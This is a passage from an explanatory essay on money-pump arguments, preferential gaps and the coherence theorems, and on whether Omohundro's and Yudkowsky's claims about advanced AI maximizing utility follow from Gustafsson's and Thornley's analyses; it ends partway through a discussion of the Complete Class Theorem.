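# Does an Agent That Cannot Be Money-Pumped Thereby Maximize a Utility Function?

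## Preferences, money pumps and three ways to avoid them

A money pump is a sequence of choices, known in advance, that can leave an agent with something worse, by its own preferences, than what it could have had. An agent is anything that deliberates and acts, usually a person. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to test patterns of preference. They argue that a pattern is at fault if it can lead someone to pay for something she could have kept for free. Many also conclude that an agent nobody can exploit in this way must have preferences so orderly that it maximizes a utility function, which is a numerical score for everything it might get. Writers on artificial intelligence have used that conclusion to predict how very capable systems would behave. But an agent can also avoid money pumps by habit, for instance by refusing trades or by remembering what it has turned down, and it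 is far from obvious that such a habit amounts to having a utility function.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Decision theory defines its terms for preference using a single relation, A ≽ B, which means that an agent regards A as at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is indifferent, written A ~ B, when both hold. When neither holds, the agent has what Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls a preferential gap.

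In a single choice, a gap looks just like indifference, because in both cases the agent has no preference between the options and may pick either. We can tell them apart by slightly improving one option and seeing whether the agent now prefers it to the other. Suppose a woman is choosing between two new cellos of the same make and does not care which she gets. A ten-dollar discount on either one would make her prefer it. Now suppose she is choosing between a cello and a small sailing boat, and again prefers neither. If we add ten dollars to the cello, she may well still have no preference between it and the boat, although she certainly prefers the cello with ten dollars to the cello alone. In that case she was not indifferent between the cello and the boat, at least if her preferences are consistent, because if she had been, she would now prefer the cello with ten dollars to the boat.

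Gustafsson calls a slightly better version of an option a sweetening (A+) and a slightly worse one a souring (A-). Even the smallest sweetening or souring breaks a tie, but a gap survives some of them. Large changes can still close a gap, as adding $50,000 to the cello probably would. Gustafsson makes this insensitivity part of what he means by a gap so that the distinction between gaps and ties has practical consequences. Otherwise, someone with perfectly orderly preferences could have all her ties relabeled as gaps and be no easier to exploit than before. He also assumes that if a small loss on the cello's side fails to settle the comparison, some small loss on the boat's side must fail to settle it too.

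Whether agents have gaps in their preferences depends partly on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) asks whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If a preference is a judgment about which option is better, as most philosophers think, a person may have no such judgment. Many economists instead treat preferences as dispositions to choose. On that view gaps seem impossible, because the agent has to choose something. The sweetening test weakens this argument somewhat. If a person sometimes takes the cello and sometimes the boat, and still does so after someone adds ten dollars to the cello, indifference would not produce that pattern of choice.

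### What it takes to have a utility function

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard account of when an agent maximizes a utility function. It concerns preferences over lotteries. We write pA + (1−p)C for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The account rests on four axioms, given here in the form that Gustafsson uses.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
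|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Independence | A strict preference survives when both options become part of a lottery with the same chance of the same third option. | If A ≻ B and 0 < p < 1, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C |
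| Continuity | No option is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it overturns a strict preference. | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then for some p and q between 0 and 1, pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if the agent ranks all lotteries by their expected utility under some function u that assigns a number to each outcome. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its utility: EU(L) = Σ pₖ · u(oₖ). A result of this form is called a representation theorem.

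An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia shows where the numbers come from. A traveler prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If she becomes indifferent when that chance is three quarters, Bangkok scores 0.75 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and 4 on a scale with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5. Both scales describe the same preferences, and so does any other that differs only in its zero point and unit.

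The theorem therefore establishes an "as if" claim. The traveler may decide by gut feeling and never have multiplied anything by a probability, but as long as her preferences fit the axioms, she can be described as maximizing expected utility. The theorem also implies that this description fails when preferences have a gap. Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so the woman's single gap between the cello and the boat means that no function u reproduces her preferences exactly.

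Nothing in the mathematics says why an agent should satisfy the axioms, and this is where money pumps come in.

### The pump for cyclic preferences

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the classic money pump in 1955, and Levy (2014) retells it in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. A university department can offer Mr. S. a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, but he also prefers assistant to full. He may think that an extra $500 doesn't make up for a one-step drop in rank, but that an extra $1,000 makes up for a two-step drop.

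Suppose Mr. S. starts with the assistant professorship. The department head offers him the associate post for $25, and he pays. The head then offers him the full professorship for another $25, and he pays again. But Mr. S. prefers being an assistant professor to being a full professor, so he pays a third $25 to switch back. He now has the post he started with and has lost $75.

The pump works only if each payment is too small to reverse a preference. Let c be the assistant post, b the associate post and a the full professorship. Mr. S. must then have a ranking of the form c ≺ b − $25 ≺ a − $50 ≺ c − $75, although he also prefers c to c − $75. Gustafsson defends the assumption that such a payment exists by arguing that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, however slim, and so should give up something to get it.

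How Mr. S. fares depends on how he handles a series of choices. Decision theorists distinguish four styles:

- A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were the only one he would ever face.
- A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best among all those now open, without asking whether he will later carry it out.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts what he would do at each later point and chooses now in the light of those predictions.
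- A resolute chooser adopts a plan and keeps to it, even where he would have chosen otherwise without the plan.

A myopic Mr. S. loses his $75. A naive Mr. S. may do no better, because he can plan to stop at the full professorship and then, once he has it, decide to pay another $25 for the assistant post.

The sophisticated Mr. S. reasons backward from the last offer, as Rabinowicz shows for a pump of this shape in *Money Pump with Foresight*. He would accept the third offer, since he prefers c − $75 to a − $50. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with c − $75, while refusing it would leave him with b − $25, which he prefers, so he would refuse. This means that accepting the first offer gets him b − $25 and refusing it gets him c. He accepts the first offer, declines the second and leaves as an associate professor, $25 poorer and content with the exchange. Rabinowicz's title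 refers to a different pump, with persistent offers, that works even on a forward-looking agent with cyclic preferences.

Resolute choice is harder to define. Rabinowicz's *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995) describes it as adjusting one's preferences to the chosen plan. Gustafsson finds six accounts in the literature. On one of them the agent knowingly acts against its preferences, and on another it loses the ability to deviate from its plan. On either of these, Mr. S. could plan to keep what he has and then turn down every offer.

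### The pump for preferential gaps

The woman with the cello has no cycle in her preferences, so the department head's method would not work on her. Gustafsson discusses a shorter set-up for people like her, the Single-Souring Money Pump. Let A be her cello, B the boat, and A- the cello with $10 less. She prefers A to A-, and she has a gap between B and each of them. A dealer tells her in advance about two offers. First, she can keep A, which ends the dealing, or swap it for B. If she swaps, the dealer will offer to return the cello in exchange for the boat and $10, so she will choose between B and A-.

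She can swap the cello for the boat without going against her preferences, because she does not prefer the cello to the boat. She can then trade the boat and $10 for the cello, because she does not prefer the boat to having the cello and $10 less. If she makes both trades, she has paid $10 for her own cello. Making both trades is a dominated strategy, because she prefers the result of another strategy available to her, staying at home.

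Foresight alone does not protect her from being money-pumped. When she tries to work backward, she finds that she might either accept or refuse the second offer, so she has no definite prediction to reason from.

But she need not lose the $10 either. She could keep the cello, or stop at the boat, without acting against any of her preferences. The pump is non-forcing because her preferences permit each losing step but don't require any of them. The department head's pump is forcing when Mr. S. chooses myopically, since he strictly prefers the trade at every step. Gustafsson concedes that a non-forcing pump is a poor way to swindle someone, since the dealer may end up having only swapped a boat for a cello. He still thinks that making both trades is irrational and that the first is the mistake, because it could lead to something worse than the cello but not to anything she prefers to it. He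 uses that principle of caution to build a longer pump that does force agents with gaps.

### Three protective rules

The most direct defense is to stop trading once the agent foresees a loss. Frederic Schick proposed this in 1986 against the money pump for cyclic preferences. Of a person who sees where the offers are leading, he wrote, "He need not act as if he wore blinders." In Levy's version, Mr. S. makes two trades, sees the pattern and refuses the third. He avoids completing the cycle, but he is now a full professor, $50 poorer, who prefers the assistant post he started with and could have kept for free. Had he stopped one trade earlier, he would have been an associate professor who would rather be a full one. Because his preferences are cyclic, whichever post he stops at, he prefers another, and if he stops before the last trade, he refuses an offer that, taken by itself, he wants.

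The woman with the cello can follow the same rule by refusing the second trade and keeping the boat. She gives up nothing she wanted more, because she never preferred A- to the boat.

A second rule replaces the vague "in sight" with a test that requires only a simple memory. It forbids choosing an option that is worse, by your own preferences, than something you have already turned down. The woman may swap the cello for the boat, but the rule then excludes A-, because A- is worse than the cello she turned down. She therefore keeps the boat. Mr. S. could use the rule too. When he takes the associate post, he turns down the assistant one. He considers the full professorship at a total cost of $50 worse than the assistant post, so he declines it and stops where his sophisticated self stopped. Unlike the woman, however, he has to decline something he prefers to what he holds. It would take a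 proof to show that the rule never requires this of agents with gaps in their preferences, in trees of any length.

The memory rule makes choices depend on the past. If the woman is offered a boat or the cello minus $10, she may take either when she has had no earlier offer, but only the boat when she has already given up the cello. Gustafsson objects to this dependence. He holds that only the options still open should affect what it is rational to choose, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, and that the cello she could have kept is a sunk cost by the time of the second offer. If he is right, the rule may protect her money but still be unjustified when she applies it.

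Under the third defense, the agent gives up what it holds only for something it strictly prefers. Economists call this rule Bewley inertia, after Truman Bewley, and it requires no memory of rejected options. It protects agents with gaps in their preferences. The woman, for example, does not strictly prefer the boat, so she refuses the first trade and keeps her cello. But the rule does not help agents with cyclic preferences, such as Mr. S., who strictly prefers what he gets in each trade and so still pays the whole $75.

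Unlike the other rules, it also requires a fact about the world, namely what counts as the agent's current holding. The result then depends on where the agent starts. If the woman had begun with the boat, she would have kept it, even with the same preferences and the same goods on offer.

Gustafsson's six accounts of resolute choice include a similar one, the Conservative Approach, on which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to leave it. He grants that this approach would block his forcing pump against gaps if rationality required agents to follow it. But he argues that rationality does not seem to require this, since it is hard to see what would be wrong with dropping a plan that the agent does not prefer to the alternative.

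### A utility function over what?

Even if the woman adopts the memory rule and nobody can take her $10, her choices do not fit any score for final outcomes. If she has turned nothing down beforehand, she may take either option when choosing between the cello and the boat, or between the boat and A-. A score that allowed this would have to rate the cello equal to the boat and the boat equal to A-, and so the cello equal to A-. But she prefers the cello to A-.

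Her behavior looks like maximization again if we describe the options more finely, by scoring histories and giving "A- after turning down A" a lower number than "the boat after turning down A". An inertial agent can be treated similarly, with a score that depends on what she owned at the start.

Redescribing options in this way can be reasonable. Levy takes a case from the philosopher John Broome, in which Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. These preferences look cyclic, but Maurice thinks staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and not when it is Rome. Staying at home therefore counts as two options, and his preferences among the resulting four options contain no cycle. Broome also saw the danger of splitting options whenever preferences look cyclic. No preferences would then count as cyclic,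 and requiring acyclic preferences would rule nothing out.

The same worry applies to the woman and her rule. She avoids the money pump but still has a preferential gap between the cello and the boat. Does avoiding the pump mean that she has a utility function? If so, does it assign values to the things she ends up with, to those things together with what she started with, or to the whole path she took to get them?

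## The case that an unexploitable agent must maximize expected utility

On one view, an agent that nobody can money-pump must have a utility function that assigns values to what the agent ends up with. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky have used this view to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Gustafsson defends it as a claim about rationality.

### From wasted trades to a forecast about AI

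*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that AI systems with harmless goals may still do harm unless people design them carefully. In a talk about that paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro appeals to the theorem that von Neumann helped to prove. He takes this to mean that an agent can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return, if it doesn't behave as if it maximizes expected utility. His example is a traveler with cyclic preferences among three cities, who drives in circles.

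Omohundro expects machines to become more rational than people. Competitors and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting. An AI system that can rewrite its own software would also look for weaknesses nobody has exploited yet, and it would have a reason to remove each one unless doing so took too many resources. Omohundro thinks that if it kept doing this, it would end up behaving like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory.

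Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, makes the argument using exchange rates. In his example, Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. This leaves her with five apples and an orange, which is worse than not trading, however many apples she thinks an orange is worth. She bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for two and three. Yudkowsky argues that if no consistent exchange rates fit an agent's trades, the agent could have rearranged them to get more of something without getting less of anything else. An agent that wastes nothing therefore trades as if everything had a value in a common unit, which we can call utility, even if it never has such a number in mind.

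Alice's case assumes only that she wants more apples and more oranges, not that she can compare the two. But exchange rates that fit her trades need not be rates she had in advance. Whether the woman with the cello swaps it for the boat and stops there or refuses the swap, her choice fits an exchange rate at which the item she ends up with is worth more. She wastes nothing either way, and her choice doesn't show that she had such a rate before she chose.

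Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument that we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximizing expected utility. Its supporters hold that, according to certain theorems, an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it this way, and that sufficiently advanced AI systems won't pursue them. Thornley denies that any such theorem exists, because the ones people cite assume Completeness.

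Yudkowsky replied that an exploiter can make up for the missing axiom. Whenever an agent can't compare two goods, the exploiter swaps them in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump, and the agent has no preference that would lead it to object. The Single-Souring Money Pump works this way, but it is non-forcing, so the woman with the cello is free to refuse the trades. Thornley answered with the memory rule, which would stop her from buying the cello back. Yudkowsky's reply succeeds only if a rational agent with gaps in its preferences must accept the exploiter's trades, and Gustafsson tries to prove that it must.

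### The Upfront Money Pump

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* as the most extensive version of the case for expected utility. Gustafsson relies on two principles throughout the book. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free by walking away. The second is that if certain preferences would force someone to be irrational in even one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet.

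He begins with cycles. In the department head's pump, a sophisticated Mr. S. protected himself by reasoning backward and stopping after one trade. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, changed the offers so that reasoning backward leads to the loss. Suppose that Mr. S. already has the full professorship, and that the department head tells him in advance about three offers:

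1. He can pay $25 to keep the full professorship, which ends the dealing.
2. If he refuses, he can swap it for the associate professorship, which also ends the dealing.
3. If he refuses again, he can swap it for the assistant professorship or keep it.

At the third offer, Mr. S. would take the assistant professorship, because he prefers it to the full professorship. Refusing the second offer would therefore make him an assistant professor. He would rather be an associate professor, so he would accept the second offer. This means that if he refuses the first offer, he will end up as an associate professor. He would rather pay $25 and remain a full professor, so he accepts the first offer and pays, although he could have kept the post for free by refusing all three offers.

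Mr. S. loses the money because he has foresight. A myopic Mr. S. would refuse to pay, refuse the associate post and then take the assistant post, all for free. Schick's advice to stop trading when he foresees a loss doesn't help the sophisticated Mr. S. The loss comes with the first trade, and if he refuses that trade, he expects to end up with something he likes even less. To keep his post for free, he would have to trust himself to turn down the assistant professorship when he wants it.

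One could object that Mr. S. does nothing wrong, because he can't make his later self refuse. Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible given Mr. S.'s preferences, but he blames those preferences, because their cyclic structure prevents Mr. S. from getting the professorship for free.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz were also answering a doubt about backward reasoning. Rabinowicz's older pump, with its persistent offers, works only if the agent trusts itself to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally, and it's unclear why it should. In the new pump, every choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the dealing, so a weaker assumption is enough. Suppose it is rational for Mr. S. to refuse the first offer. He then still trusts his own judgment at the second. If refusing the second offer were rational too, he would expect to take the assistant post next, but he prefers the associate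 post he can have now. He would therefore accept the second offer, so refusing the first was not rational after all. If a one-cent difference never reverses his preferences, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can lengthen the series until he pays more than a million dollars at the first offer.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed a rule, self-regulation, that is close to a resolve to stop. An agent following it avoids, if it can, any option that may lead to a result it would not have picked from all the results available at the start. Mr. S. would not pick the full professorship less $25 when he could pick the full professorship for free, so he refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies that the reasoning about the three offers still applies to Mr. S., whatever rule he adopts. Gustafsson also designs a pump with lotteries in which both options at the first step lead to results that Mr. S. would not have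 picked, so the rule gives him no guidance and he pays.

### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson builds his forcing pump for agents like the woman with the cello. Suppose her gap between the cello and the boat remains if she loses $20 along with the cello or $10 along with the boat. She owns the cello, and a dealer tells her in advance what offers he will make, stopping if she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What Gustafsson concludes |
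|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps the cello and pays $10. | She gets offer 2. | She must accept. |
| 2 | She keeps the cello and pays $20. | She gets offer 3. | She may do either. |
| 3 | She swaps the cello for the boat. | She gets offer 4. | She must accept. |
| 4 | She swaps the cello and $10 for the boat. | She keeps the cello for free. | She may do either. |

The argument again uses backward induction. At the fourth offer, she has a preferential gap between the cello and the boat minus $10, so neither choice is irrational.

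At the third choice, she can take the boat or go on. If she goes on, she may end up with the boat minus $10, which is worse than the boat, or with the cello, which she doesn't prefer to the boat. Going on could therefore turn out worse than taking the boat but not better, so Gustafsson holds that she must take the boat.

At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between the boat and the cello less $20. She has a gap between these too, so she could choose either.

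At the first offer, she can pay $10 for the cello or go on. If she goes on, she may end up with the cello less $20, which is worse than the cello less $10, or with the boat, which she doesn't prefer to the cello less $10. By the same reasoning as at the third offer, she must pay. She has then spent $10 on a cello she could have kept for free by refusing all four times.

Gustafsson calls the principle behind her first and third choices Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose you can take something now, or move on to a choice between a slightly worse version of it and another thing that you don't prefer to the worse version. Under the principle, you should take what you can have now. Following it protects the woman in the Single-Souring Money Pump, because she keeps the cello, but leads her to pay in the longer pump.

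### The assumptions behind it

Gustafsson lists ten assumptions for this argument.

| Assumption | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Backward induction | The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least at points it can reach without choosing irrationally. |
| Principle of Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free. |
| Preferential Invulnerability | Preferences that would force someone to be irrational in one possible situation are irrational in all. |
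| Possibility of the pump | Someone could face these four offers. |
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | A gap survives some small loss on at least one side. |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | If a gap survives a small loss on one side, it also survives some small loss on the other. |
| Irrationality of Single Sourings | It is irrational to give up an option and then choose a slightly worse version of it, if you knew what was coming. |
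| Rational Decomposition | If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational. |
| Future-Choice Independence | Whether a choice is rational now doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. |
| Decision-Tree Separability | Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, and not on what it has passed up. |

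The pump fails without Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity. If any loss on the boat's side made the woman prefer the cello, she would certainly keep the cello at the fourth offer. Refusing the earlier offers would then carry no risk, and she would never have to pay. Gustafsson defends the assumption by arguing that a gap reflects some perplexity about how two things compare, and that this perplexity should make an agent insensitive to small losses on either side if it does so on one.

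He derives Minimal Unidimensional Precaution from four of the other assumptions. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, the woman acts irrationally if she makes both trades. By Rational Decomposition, at least one of the two trades must then be irrational. By Decision-Tree Separability, the second is not, because she can no longer have the cello without paying $10, and she doesn't prefer the boat to the cello less $10. The first trade must therefore be irrational. By Future-Choice Independence, it is irrational even if she then keeps the boat and loses nothing.

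### How the three defenses resist the argument

A woman who follows the memory rule never pays in the Precaution Money Pump. By the fourth offer, she has turned down the boat, so the rule excludes the boat less $10 and she keeps the cello. She can therefore safely refuse the third offer. At the second offer, the rule excludes paying $20, because she has just declined to pay $10. She can see from the start that refusing will leave her with the cello or the boat, neither of which is worse than the cello less $10, so she has no reason to pay $10 at the first offer. If rationality requires her to follow the rule, Decision-Tree Separability is false, because what she may choose at the fourth offer depends on what she turned down at the third.

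The memory rule also protects Mr. S. from the Upfront Money Pump. After he turns down the associate post, the rule forbids him to take the assistant post, which he likes less than the associate post, so he keeps the full professorship without paying. As in the department head's first pump, the rule makes him refuse something he prefers to what he holds.

The woman can apply Schick's rule in two ways. She might hold that accepting the fourth offer would be irrational when it comes, because she could have had the boat without paying. She would then also reject Decision-Tree Separability. Or she might hold that refusing the third offer and accepting the fourth are each rational, although doing both is not. In that case she would reject Rational Decomposition.

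Rabinowicz, whose example Gustafsson discusses, has defended the second position. It treats a person with a gap as undecided between two complete rankings. The boat is better than the cello at either price on the first ranking and worse on the second. Swapping the cello for the boat therefore makes sense on the first ranking, and paying $10 to swap back makes sense on the second, but doing both is a loss on either. Gustafsson objects that if no single choice is irrational, the agent never has a reason to turn back.

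Bewley inertia also lets the woman keep her cello for free, because none of the four offers gives her anything she strictly prefers to it. If inertia is only a habit, Gustafsson would still call her refusal of the third offer a mistake. Inertia blocks his argument only if rationality requires it. Whether she may accept the boat less $10 would then depend on which item she owns as well as on her preferences. Someone who defends this requirement must either reject Decision-Tree Separability or count ownership as part of what the agent gets.

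### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

All three defenses require the agent to let the past guide its choices, as resolute choice does. Gustafsson rejects all six accounts of resolute choice as answers to money-pump arguments.

An agent might follow its plan even when it prefers to abandon it. Gustafsson thinks this is plainly irrational, because the descriptions of the outcomes already include everything the agent cares about. If the agent still prefers to abandon the plan, it has no reason to follow it.

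An agent might instead escape the pump by changing its preferences to fit the plan. Mr. S., for example, could decide to like the full professorship best. Gustafsson counts this as a victory for money-pump arguments, because Mr. S. would be giving up the preferences that the argument condemned.

People can usually break their plans. If Mr. S. can bind himself to a plan so that he can't do anything else, like Odysseus tied to the mast, then binding himself is an extra option that the original problem didn't include. We could add that option with a penalty large enough that he would not want to use it.

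Some defenders appeal to a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that if the agent cares about being steadfast, its ordinary preferences should already reflect this. That leads to the fine-grained account, on which the agent cares about how it reached an outcome. It therefore views having the cello and $10 less differently if it could have had the cello for free. Gustafsson considers such a preference irrational, because the missed chance to get the cello for free is a sunk cost by then.

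Gustafsson allows some facts about the past to matter. The economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. She is indifferent between the children before the toss, but prefers to give Abigail the treat once Abigail wins. Gustafsson accepts this preference because a fair result differs from an unfair one. He sees no such difference between paying $10 for a cello that used to be free and paying $10 for one that was never free.

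The last account, the Conservative Approach, would block the Precaution Money Pump if rationality required agents to keep to a plan unless they prefer to leave it. Gustafsson asks why it would be irrational for the woman to take the boat less $10 at the fourth offer if she had planned to keep the cello. When she made her plan, the only thing wrong with ending up with the boat less $10 was that she could have had the boat for free. That is no longer possible, so he sees no reason why she must keep to the plan.

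One objection is that Gustafsson gives too little reason to disregard memory. He assumes that the woman knows all the offers in advance, and she presumably remembers the ones she has refused. Under Decision-Tree Separability, she may remember them but can't count them as reasons. People who dwell on sunk costs are usually criticized because doing so makes them lose more, for instance by pouring money into a failing project. The woman's memory instead keeps her from paying for nothing, and it never makes her give up something she prefers. It is also odd to condemn her two trades by comparing the result with the cello she gave up, but not let her use that comparison when she can still avoid the loss. Gustafsson answers that the comparison should have guided her first choice, but this will satisfy only those who already think it can't properly guide the second.

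### Avoiding a choice that one could safely make

Minimal Unidimensional Precaution is also open to objection. It requires the woman to take the boat at the third offer because she might later choose the boat less $10. But nobody will force her to choose that. She can refuse both the third and fourth offers and keep her cello without ever acting against her preferences.

The principle also seems to treat her gap as a tie. If she were indifferent between the cello and the boat, even a tiny risk of losing $10 could reasonably settle her choice. But her gap remains even when the boat comes with a certain loss of $10, so it is hard to see why a mere risk of that loss should oblige her to take the boat now.

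Gustafsson's derivation makes no assumption about how likely a person thinks she is to choose badly later. He therefore argues that its premises are just as plausible when she is certain that she will choose well, perhaps because she has a fixed rule for such cases, even though she then seems to need no precaution. He thinks we find this result puzzling because we suspect that it would be irrational for her to depart from her rule. If it were, his argument would fail, but Decision-Tree Separability would also be false. The case for precaution therefore depends on Decision-Tree Separability, as does the case against the memory rule.

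### What the other axioms owe to Completeness

Gustafsson's argument against cycles doesn't depend on Completeness, but his arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity do. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between A and C. This violates Transitivity without forming a cycle. Gustafsson replaces A with A-, a slightly worse version that she still prefers to B. Because any small loss breaks a tie, she prefers C to A-. Her preferences for B over C, C over A- and A- over B form a cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump works on her. If she had neither a preference nor indifference between A and C, she might also have no preference between C and A-, and no cycle would form. Gustafsson rules out that case by appealing to Completeness. His argument for Independence assumes Completeness and Transitivity, and his argument for Continuity assumes all three.

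The argument for Continuity is weaker, even if we grant the other axioms. An agent that violates Continuity may pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of something better, which Gustafsson calls almost a money pump. He mentions a rule, Stochastic Leximin, that violates Continuity but satisfies the other three axioms, and that nobody can exploit for a sure loss. An agent that follows this rule does not maximize expected utility in the usual sense. To defend Continuity, he therefore needs the stronger premise that a rational agent also avoids losses that are only almost certain.

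### From what is rational to what AI systems will do

Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires. He doesn't claim that people with cyclic preferences are likely to lose money, so he isn't troubled by how rarely anyone meets a dealer with the right series of offers, or by evidence that people don't let themselves be pumped repeatedly. He thinks that if they escape by revising their preferences, they have learned the lesson of the argument.

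It does matter for a forecast about AI, which depends on whether a system will meet exploiters or search for its own weaknesses, and on how it will deal with any weaknesses it finds. *AI prediction case study 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Omohundro's paper, grants that others could exploit a system that doesn't maximize expected utility, but points out that this doesn't directly imply that the system will come to maximize it.

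*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises a further objection, that computing expected utility consistently is intractable. It cites the philosopher Adam Bales for the view that behaving like a maximizer can take a lot of resources and bring only limited benefits. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence is usually too hard to compute, but adds that we may be unable to spot the remaining mistakes of a machine much more intelligent than we are, so it will look coherent to us. Gustafsson answers a related worry about Completeness, that no limited mind could rank every pair of options. He says an agent needs only a procedure that would produce a ranking whenever it compared two options, just as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum.

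A system could have such a procedure without needing it to avoid exploitation. Suppose Gustafsson is right that the memory rule is irrational. If the rule still protects a system in every series of offers, the system loses nothing by following it, and the pressure Omohundro describes gives it no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences.

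## The case that no theorem forces complete preferences

Gustafsson argues for Completeness from premises about rationality, and people can reject those premises. Writers on AI have often made the stronger claim that mathematical theorems settle the matter. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* quotes more than a dozen papers and posts that make this claim or something close to it. Thornley examined the six results these writers cite and found that none shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies.

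### Three representation theorems

Completeness is one of the four axioms that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assumes, and neither the axioms nor the conclusion refers to dominated strategies. If the woman with the cello has a preferential gap, the theorem implies that no utility function represents her preferences, but it does not imply that she will ever lose $10.

We can prove directly that no function fits her preferences. Let A be the cello, A+ the cello with $10 and B the boat. She prefers A+ to A and has a gap between B and each of them. Suppose a function u gives one option a higher number than another exactly when she prefers the first.

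1. She prefers neither A nor B to the other, so u(A) = u(B).
2. She prefers neither A+ nor B to the other, so u(A+) = u(B).
3. Therefore u(A+) = u(A), but she prefers A+ to A, so u(A+) > u(A), which is a contradiction.

We could assign a score of 1 to the cello, 2 to the boat and 3 to the cello with $10. These scores would respect her one preference, but they would add two she lacks, for the boat over the cello and for the cello with $10 over the boat.

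Leonard Savage's theorem derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences among acts, provided those preferences satisfy his postulates. In his framework, which *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) sets out, an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world. His first postulate is that the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of all acts. This is a lot to ask, because he counts every assignment of consequences to states as an act, including one that gives the woman the boat if it rains in Paris and the cello if it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention later proofs that need fewer acts, but the agent must still rank the acts that remain.

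Ethan Bolker proved a theorem for Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the agent ranks propositions, including propositions about what it will do. One ranking usually fits many different pairs of probabilities and utilities, which a commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes as a built-in form of imprecision. But all these pairs yield the same complete ranking, so this imprecision does not allow for incomplete preferences.

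Jeffrey himself did not require Completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that someone could fill the gaps without breaking the other rules, and most decision theorists have followed him. The woman meets this requirement, since the scores of 1, 2 and 3 are one way to fill the gaps in her preferences.

### Theorems about belief

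A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a man is 60 percent confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60 percent confident that it won't. He pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. He has spent $1.20 and will get back $1 whatever the weather.

This argument is about avoiding sure losses, but its conclusion concerns only degrees of belief. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) recounts how Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used it to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. David Lewis used a version with bets at different times to argue that people should plan to update on new evidence by the standard rule, conditionalization. The argument assumes that the man's confidence fixes the price he will pay for each bet, and that he is willing to pay the two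 prices together. It doesn't settle whether he can compare a cello with a boat, so the woman could have faultless beliefs about the weather and still have a gap in her preferences.

Cox's theorem is even less relevant to the question, because it doesn't involve preferences or choices. It shows that if degrees of belief satisfy certain conditions, they have the same structure as probabilities.

### The Complete Class Theorem

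Yudkowsky relied most on a result from statistics. The post *Complete Class* recommends it as a foundation for decision theory because it starts from the outcomes of decisions.

A decision rule specifies what an agent does given each possible observation, and a loss function measures how bad each action is in each state of the world. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Abraham Wald obtained the first key results, and *On Experiments* (2025) states the theorem simply: a rule is admissible if and only if it minimizes expected loss under some assignment of probabilities to the states.

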